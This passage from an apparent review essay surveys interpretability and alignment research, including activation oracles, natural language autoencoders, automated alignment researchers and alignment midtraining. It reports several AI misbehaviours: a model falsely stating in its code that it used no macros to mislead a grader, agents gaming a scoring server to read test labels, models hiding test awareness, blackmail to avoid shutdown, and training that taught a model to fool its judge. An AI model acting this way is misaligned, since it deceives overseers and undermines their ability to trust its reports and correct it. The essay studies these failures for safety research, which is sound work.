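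- **Sycophancy.** The model changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to match the user's preference, but its written reasoning never mentioned the preference. The oracle's AUROC for detecting this was between 0.55 and 0.60, close to chance. A linear probe scored 0.77, but on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.
- **Missing information.** The model worked on a puzzle with or without a fact it needed, and the researchers inserted identical words into both solutions. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases.

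The last result is the most direct evidence that the oracle was relying on the text, because the model's situation changed while the text stayed the same. But the activations at a neutral phrase such as "No, because it's a" may contain little information about a fact missing from an earlier prompt. If a linear probe could tell the two situations apart from those activations, that would show the information was there and the oracle failed to report it.

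The sycophancy result is weaker evidence. The test set had 10 prompts with the user's preference and 10 without. If the score of 0.60 comes from only 20 independent responses, its 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, which includes the probe's score.

The oracle did succeed at some things. When the researchers added a faint pirate-themed signal to a model's activations, the oracle began to mention the sea before the model's own writing had visibly changed. It also correctly explained why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning in about 5% of 2,300 cases, not counting those that another model could solve from the text. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases, the oracle updated its explanation correctly in only eight, each time by repeating a word from just before the activations.

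Jakkli and colleagues attributed the failures to the oracles' training data and methods "rather than a fundamental ceiling". The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, calls the results a "meaningful negative update" on the released oracles, but says the limitations look fixable. Their explanation was easy to test because they named specific remedies, such as training on the model's own reasoning and teaching the oracle to admit uncertainty, neither of which requires a more capable model.

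### Better training without a larger model

In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried several improvements to activation oracles with Qwen3-8B (*Building Better Activation Oracles*). Nanda, a critic of the original oracles, and Karvonen, one of their inventors, both worked on the study.

The most useful change was replacing the LatentQA questions. To write each new question, a language model split another model's reasoning in two and asked something about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it using activations from the first part. The researchers also trained on text that Qwen had written, used five neighbouring layers instead of one and inserted the activations more strongly.

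Together these changes raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details, but Bauer and colleagues described the gains in capability as "marginal" and the gains in ease of use as substantial.

In one of the new tests, the oracle reads the same words in different contexts, much like in the missing-information task. The retrained oracle did considerably better on this test, which suggests that it was relying less on the text alone. This is the closest anyone came to repeating the March experiment. The model's size stayed the same, so the improvement came from training.

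Bauer and colleagues also disputed the sycophancy result. On their version of the task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83. It usually answered "No", but it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model had been sycophantic. They concluded that the earlier result came largely from measuring accuracy.

But Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC, so this can't be the whole explanation. If they calculated it from the oracle's yes-or-no answers instead of the probabilities behind them, the bias towards "No" would have lowered it too. The two tests also used different models and questions. Whatever the reason, an unmodified oracle for a smaller model scored much better, so a lack of capability is unlikely to have caused the original failure.

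The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for narrow tasks usually matched linear probes, a simpler method, but never clearly beat them. In a test of identifying why a model was about to reconsider, an oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and did better with 50.

Repeated sampling made the oracle's answers more reliable without further training. On the secret-word task, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when the researchers kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, but this left answers to only 19.4% of the questions.

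### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs someone to ask the right question, and the question itself may prompt a plausible guess. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. The NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

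1. Claude reads pieces of text and describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The researchers use these descriptions to give both models some initial training.
2. The first model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a written explanation.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the error ‖h − ĥ‖² is small. The reconstructor also learns to reduce this error.

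The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The initial training brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. If guessing the average gives an error of 100, the error therefore fell from 60 or 70 to between 20 and 40.

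The reward doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and reordering their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested NLAs in an auditing game. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the behaviour. Agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability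 tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

This is an advantage over the baseline, although most investigations still failed. If ten investigations each had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one would find the motive about 72% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which of the ten reports were right.

The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer where they knew earlier work had found signs of the hidden motive. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer included some of the odd behaviours but not the motive, and in a real audit, auditors would not know in advance which layer to use. The advantage also disappeared when agents could search the part of the training data that described the supposed flaws, because a simple search usually found the motive.

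### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. These explanations led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

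In another case, a faulty tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal computation supported this.

Mythos Preview broke a task's rule against using macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Explanations of its activations described this as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading anyone.

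The auditors also looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic reported such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests of destructive behaviour while coding. It reported them in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

Nobody can check these percentages against what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect a model's suspicion. The signs became more common when they strengthened an internal signal associated with testing, and tended to become less common when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to suspicion. But the percentages are only useful for comparison, because the researchers counted a response if any of 50 sampled explanations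 mentioned a test. Even a false alarm rate of one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses.

The case studies are more convincing where the researchers confirmed an explanation by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. The case studies support using NLAs to suggest what to investigate, but they don't show how often an unconfirmed explanation is right.

### Model size and training length

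The May paper compares NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. All three NLAs became more informative as training continued. The NLA for Opus 4.6, the most capable model, did best on four of five tests, although it explained less of the variance than the others throughout training.

This is only weak evidence that more capable models make better NLAs, because the three also differed in how many steps they trained for and how much computing power each step used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose these settings separately for each model and wrote that the results were not "a controlled comparison across model scale". The paper therefore shows an effect of training but does not isolate the effect of model size.

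Longer training doesn't always help either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every score improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs got worse at identifying when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Information that is useful to an auditor may do little to help reconstruct an activation, so training can replace it.

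To separate the effects, researchers could train NLAs for models of several sizes from one family, with the same data and number of steps. They could also keep the model under study fixed and vary only the explainer, as Bills and colleagues did with neurons. The second experiment would show whether a better explainer is enough.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic compared models more directly in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought and what the thought was about. The most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best, but Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time.

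All the models took the same test, so this result is better evidence for an effect of capability than a comparison between separate papers. But the models also differed in their later training, which Lindsey found could strongly affect the results. The experiment tested whether models with no special training in explaining activations noticed an artificial signal. The result gives some reason to expect better explanations from stronger models, but doesn't show that an activation oracle or NLA would improve in the same way.

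### Invented details

NLAs often make false claims about the text that produced an activation. Claims about the text's general theme are more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

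*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this is a flaw in the method's goal. An explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if a verbaliser always wrote "dogs" for activations about cats and "cats" for activations about dogs, the reconstructor could learn the swap and restore every activation perfectly.

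An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B shows that something similar can happen. The experimenters trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in its initial descriptions false, then ran the same reinforcement learning. They scored the explanations by whether their claims fitted the text:

| Initial descriptions | Variance explained after initial training | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after initial training | Plausible claims at the end |
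|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible, so a good reconstruction score is very weak evidence that an explanation is true. The normal NLA also became less truthful during training.

The false descriptions were still partly informative because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. That word seems to matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA whose initial training used only the final paragraph of each description, which discusses the last word, still reached 0.67.

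Training removed some kinds of nonsense. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds. Because it was always the same, it took up space without helping to identify the activation. A false statement that varies with the text can help identify the activation, and correcting it does not increase the verbaliser's reward.

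The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard recipe, so the figures may not apply to Claude. A much larger share of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were accurate, although it explained less of the variance. A more capable model might therefore confabulate less, but the two NLAs also differed in their data and training, and different people measured their accuracy. Repeating the false-description experiment with larger models would test this. If they also kept nearly all of the false claims, greater capability would not fix the problem.

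Researchers have had some success by changing the training instead. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims during a short final stage, which made the explanations more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When they used this reward throughout training, the NLA avoided errors mainly by becoming vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the reconstructor to model a range of activations that would fit an explanation, rather than a single best guess. This limited the growth of false claims in NLAs for models from three families.

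### Competition from models that read the text

An auditor also has to learn more from an explanation of activations than from the conversation. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with information that Qwen3-8B could not reliably report, such as the native language of an essay's author. Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's explanations than when it read the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate with only the essay.

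The NLA did help Qwen, so the positive result is sound. But an auditor with access to Opus 4.8 would gain little from it on these tasks, because the stronger model can infer the same facts from the text. Better language models can therefore turn a positive result into a null one by improving the baseline. The NLA could still help when the model under study is the strongest available or hides something that leaves no trace in its writing.

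*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several ways to detect behaviour such as sycophancy, lying and reward hacking in Qwen3.6-27B. An activation oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, while a more capable outside model that read the conversation scored 0.828. The difference is small, and one of the tests had only 40 examples. Still, the oracle did not beat the outside model, even though Qwen3.6-27B is much larger than Qwen3-8B.

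The best method, which scored 0.907, trained Qwen to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role. The researchers checked most of these answers against what the model did. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing the weights of the model under study seems to have mattered more than size. However, the best method does not explain individual activations.

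Some important questions may be unanswerable even with access to a model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing cite an August 2026 study in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a more capable explainer would not help, because the activations would lack the information it needs.

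### A new method, not a reversal

The success of NLAs does not reverse the null result about activation oracles. NLAs learn by reconstructing activations rather than by answering questions with known answers, and Anthropic tested them on different models and tasks. To reverse the null result, an improved activation oracle would have to pass the tests that the original failed.

Bauer and colleagues did part of this. Their retrained oracle made better use of activations when the text stayed the same, which supports Jakkli and colleagues' view that training was one of the obstacles. The null result has therefore partly expired for activation oracles as a method, but because of better training rather than a more capable model.

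NLAs have not overturned the null results about sparse autoencoders either. Those results came mostly from classification tasks with plenty of labelled examples, where a linear probe did well. Sparse autoencoders also did not reliably help in the auditing game, which had no such labels.

Activation oracles may also need more capable models. Researchers could test this by applying the improved training to models of several sizes and repeating the missing-information task, using a linear probe to check that the activations contain the answer. If the probe could distinguish the two situations at every size but even the largest oracle could not, there would be little reason to blame the failure on limited capability.

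## Positive results that did not survive larger models or production

Positive results can expire as models improve. In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, overseers generally won less often as the capability gap between them and the systems they oversaw widened. In a study by Kenton and colleagues, training a generator with a weak judge first made it more accurate, then taught it to fool the judge. A result from small models, whether a success or a failure, applies to large ones only if whatever produced it is still present.

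Positive results have an extra weakness because researchers usually follow up the best of many attempts, and the best score is partly luck. If 100 equally good methods get scores that differ only by chance, the top score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high. The method that got it will probably score lower in a second test, even on the same model.

### Automated researchers and a weak teacher

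Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It imitates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6.

The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, the student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

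PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with true labels − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher were 60% accurate and a student trained on true labels were 80% accurate, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Each Claude agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its predictions. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, because agents without a starting point soon converged on similar ideas. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

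Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports how two of the methods did on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method asks the untrained strong model, in several ways, which of two replies is better, and measures how strongly it favours one. It uses these preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, trains the student on corrected labels, then repeats the correction using the trained student. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 its best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which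 was within the noise.

Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows that a different method achieved the top score of 0.97. Neither account reports a production test of that method.

Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they made the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

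A lack of capability is an unlikely explanation, because Sonnet 4 is far more capable than the four-billion-parameter student. The measurement explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it fairly easily by letting the model reason before choosing, then checking whether its preferences identify wrong labels. If the preferences did identify them and the method still didn't help, the explanation would be wrong. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the result doesn't establish that size was the problem. A gain within the noise is also compatible with a small real benefit.

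The scores on the small models may have been too high as well. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could use feedback from the test data to guide their search. Some trained many copies with different random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, and the good results on mathematics suggest that the winning method did not succeed by luck alone.

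The search may also have discarded ideas that would work on larger models. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with the small models, but Wen and colleagues think these methods might succeed with more capable ones. So the success and several of the null results from these experiments may hold only for small models.

### Methods that carried over to larger models

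A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had more success. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents worked on models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and audited the best methods with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations.

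According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. When the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gains on the hidden benchmark held for all ten behaviours.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn from a weaker model's labels | Reduce one kind of bad behaviour |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
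| Tests that guided the search | One set of chat preferences | Three to five benchmarks |
| Size of the models in the search | Four billion parameters (student) | About two to seven billion |
| Test on a larger model | Claude Sonnet 4, with new data and production training | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, with the same hidden benchmark |
| Outcome | +0.5 points, within the noise | Gains held up |

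The number of benchmarks seems to have mattered. Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed 2.0% of the gap on a third. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and almost none of the improvement carried over to benchmarks the teams had not optimised for.

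This experiment tested transfer between benchmarks, not between model sizes, so it doesn't show that a broader search in April would have produced a method that worked on Sonnet 4. The August methods also had an easier test. Even a model 4.7 times the size of a seven-billion-parameter model has only about 33 billion parameters, and the researchers did not switch to new data and a production training system at the same time.

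Chen and colleagues did test a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents searched directly on that model and used the same audit to choose between attempts. The result is evidence that such a search can work at production scale, but it doesn't show whether a method found on small models would still work there.

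The claim that the methods preserved general capability is also uncertain. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten main runs, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, and the check could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The drop in every run suggests that the methods did reduce capability, but the check was too weak to confirm it.

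Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Research on an earlier stage of training gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Language models learn about AI partly from stories and articles in which AI systems misbehave, and may come to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a temptation and acted well.

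The models then answered questions about similar dilemmas, each with one good and one bad option. The documents reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. The advantage remained after later training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, those trained with the documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained without them. Most of the benefit appeared even when the documents were added only in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

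Tice and colleagues acknowledged that their models were far behind the best available, that two-option questions are a simple test and that they had not included reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, included reinforcement learning and used more realistic tests. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. One trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, another on a similar amount about badly behaved AI, and the third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and related questions.

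The further the tests were from the documents, the less difference the documents made:

- On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. The harm from documents about bad behaviour also tended to disappear with reasoning training.
- On five of seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well. Each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the version with no such documents.
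- On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

The chat results suggest that reading about AI safety may have helped a little, whether or not the AI systems in the documents behaved well.

This null result comes from one model and one training recipe. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that the documents were all of one kind, and that adding them earlier might have worked better. The researchers also left out safety training, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. All three versions scored much higher on the original questions than Tice and colleagues' models had, which left less room for the documents to help.

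Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a different training method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. In separate runs with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

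However, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and code, so both results could be right. Kutasov and colleagues show that OpenAI's null result does not apply to every kind of midtraining, but they don't show that the effects of their own midtraining would last through OpenAI's training. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, alongside other changes that make their separate effect hard to measure.

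*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied model size and later training separately. In its fictional world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. After midtraining on documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

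The problem also appeared in models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, so the success depended more on consistent later training than on size. The type of training also mattered in another model, where midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points with supervised examples but by only 8 with reinforcement learning when the model answered without written reasoning. In ordinary conversation, the GLM model that no longer followed the charter discussed and endorsed it about as often as the one that still did, so a developer who relied on chat tests would have concluded that the midtraining had survived.

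A null result from the same study seems not to have held for larger models. Midtraining had no effect on a four-billion-parameter model at any amount tried, up to 50 million tokens, but it affected the larger models. Some of those received far more midtraining, and most conditions had only one training run, so size may not fully explain the difference.

### Written reasoning as a window on the model

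Developers can also monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, but this is informative only if the answer depends on that reasoning. Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that on many tasks more capable models depended on it less, and suggested using smaller models where faithful reasoning matters. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned whether their measure could be separated from accuracy. By late 2026, the effect of model size seemed to depend on the task. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track letters as they swapped boxes, then changed one step in the models' written work. The smallest Qwen3 models followed the altered step to its wrong conclusion 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters,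 did so 97% to 100% of the time. No model could reliably handle four or more swaps without writing the steps down. But with only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest assistant model to 58% in the largest, so written reasoning may become less necessary for a given task as models improve. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined a separate question, whether models mention what influenced them, and found no strong relationship with size across 12 open models. Xin also cites research from 2026 in which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor, though less so when the deciding factors shaped the intermediate reasoning. The 2023 trend is not a general rule, but the newer success covers only models up to 14 billion parameters on a task that requires written steps.

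### The cost of each mistake

Successes and null results may both expire, but mistakes about them have different costs. Suppose a method worked on an earlier model and has probability p of working on the current one. Relying on it when it no longer works costs F, and giving it up when it still works costs D. Relying on it is the better choice only if

p > F / (F + D)

If a false sense of safety would do ten times as much harm as giving up a useful method, the developer should be more than 91% confident that the method still works before relying on it.

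An old null result usually leads to a lower-stakes decision about whether to run the experiment again. If finding a working method would be worth 20 times the cost of the new experiment, a chance of just over 5% is enough to justify it. A method with a 10% chance of working on current models would therefore be worth testing, even though that chance is too low to rely on the method.

Researchers also discover the two mistakes in different ways. Anthropic learned from a held-out test that its method brought no clear benefit to Sonnet 4. Without a suitable test, researchers can miss that a positive result no longer holds, as would have happened with the charter if they had looked only at conversations. Wrongly discarding a method causes no visible failure, so the mistake can last for years if nobody repeats the experiment.

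Discarding a method can occasionally do more harm than keeping it, for example if the developer replaces it with something worse. A method that probably no longer works can still be worth keeping as an extra check if it costs little to run, the developer will release the model anyway, and the developer does not remove another safeguard because of it.

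## How to tell a capability limit from an excuse

Whether an old null result is worth retesting depends on how likely the method is to work with current models. The people who know a method best are often its advocates, and they can blame any failure on weak models. Sometimes they are right. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, criticism barely helped small models improve their summaries but did help larger ones.

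The explanation that the model was not strong enough fits every null result equally well. Somebody can always imagine a stronger model, so if this explanation needs no evidence of its own, no experiment can count against the method. A method that works only above some level of capability and a method that never works will produce the same results until models reach that level. Researchers need evidence beyond the null result to tell them apart earlier.

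### Saving a theory from a failed prediction

Physicists had this problem long before AI researchers did. The French physicist Pierre Duhem discussed it in a 1906 book, translated into English as *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954). *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes him as writing that "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test", only a whole group of them. When a prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

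A debate experiment also jointly tests the assumptions that judges can recognise a good argument, that the debaters can produce one, that the baseline is fair and that the sample is large enough. The argument over DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was about which assumption to blame. Marks blamed the idea that classifiers based on a few concepts work better on unfamiliar data, while Nanda thought the SAEs had probably failed to find the right concepts. A commenter suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the labels. If so, an SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly could still lose to a probe fitted to the labels.

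Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that scientists can save any hypothesis by changing another assumption, though some philosophers have read him that way. The replacement assumption still has to fit the other evidence. For example, anyone who blames the 2022 debate results on weak language models has to explain why debate failed when people wrote the arguments.

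Astronomy has two examples. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of it. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were reasonable when he made them because they gave astronomers something to look for.

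Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the theory easier to test. An assumption that merely explains away the failure is ad hoc. "The debaters were too weak" is ad hoc because it removes a failed prediction and adds no new one. Popper's rule would allow the claim that "debate will add ten points once the critic is 20 points more accurate than the judge", because an experiment could show that it is false.

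Imre Lakatos thought that philosophers should judge a series of theories over time. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he described research programmes whose members keep a central idea and change the assumptions around it when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after they happen. In debate, the central idea might be that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and the surrounding assumptions include those about the number of turns and how much of the evidence the judge can see. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debaters needed to answer each other, which was a proper prediction, and it failed in their next experiment.

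Lakatos also argued that a few early failures are not enough reason to abandon a young programme, because its first versions are crude and researchers need time to work out which surrounding assumptions are wrong. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, this advice could excuse any programme, since one that is degenerating today might recover later. Lakatos replied that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record. For oversight research, this suggests that somebody can reasonably keep working on debate after several null results, but shouldn't tell a developer to rely on it.

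Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), is the most useful one for a single experiment. Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. An experiment with 100 judgments per arm does not severely test the claim that "debate brings no ten-point benefit", because it would miss a benefit of that size about two times in three. The claim that "debate needs stronger models" has to meet the same standard, so its supporters need an experiment that would probably give a different result if capability didn't matter.

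### How much five null results should change

To see how quickly repeated failures should lower confidence in a method, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that it never works, and a 10% chance each that it starts working at capability level 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Once it starts working, it also works at every higher level. A test detects a working method 80% of the time and never reports a benefit that isn't there.

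If the test at level 1 finds nothing, the possibility that the method already works there shrinks from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. The possibilities for levels 2 to 5 still add up to 0.40, and "never works" is still 0.50. The chance that the method works at one of the five levels is therefore

(0.02 + 0.40) / (0.02 + 0.40 + 0.50) ≈ 46%

Repeating this for each level gives:

| Null results so far | Chance that the method works at one of the five levels | Chance that the next test finds a benefit |
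|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 8% |
| Level 1 | 46% | 10% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 39% | 12% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 31% | 14% |
| Levels 1 to 4 | 20% | 16% |
| Levels 1 to 5 | 5% | 4%, if the researcher repeats level 5 |

One null result at a low level should hardly change anyone's mind. After four null results, the researcher should be much more doubtful about the method but also more hopeful about the next test, because most of the remaining chance of success is at level 5. An advocate who says the method might work on the next model can therefore be right, even if a sceptic is also right that its prospects look worse every year.

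The advocate is wrong to add a level after each failure. If a null result at level 1 leads her to add level 6 and again give 10% to each of five levels, her estimate returns to 50%. She could repeat this forever without lowering it. But she gave level 6 no chance before the test, and a failure at level 1 is no reason to give it one now.

She could have allowed for more levels from the beginning. If she had put 5% on each of ten levels, five null results would still leave a one-in-three chance that the method works at one of the remaining levels. That is a legitimate reason for patience, but she would have had to say at the start that the method had only a 25% chance of working by level 5, rather than promise results soon and then treat their absence as expected.

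The chance also falls more slowly when the tests are weak. A test with 100 judgments per arm has only a 32% chance of detecting a method that produces a ten-point gain. Five null results from such tests leave a 27% chance instead of 5%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but if all five use the same bad prompt, the last four add little evidence.

### Five tests of the explanation

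The philosophy and the arithmetic suggest five tests for anyone who says that a method failed because models were too weak:

1. They stated the capability level and the expected size of the effect beforehand.
2. The benefit grows with capability within a single experimental design.
3. A mechanism that researchers can measure separately predicts where the method will succeed.
4. The method beats a baseline that uses the same stronger model.
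5. They have named a result that would make them give up.

Someone who blames a null result on limited capability should state beforehand what level of capability the method needs, whose capability matters, and how large an effect to expect. Otherwise they can raise the required level after each new null result, or count a one-point gain as success, though almost any method will produce one somewhere.

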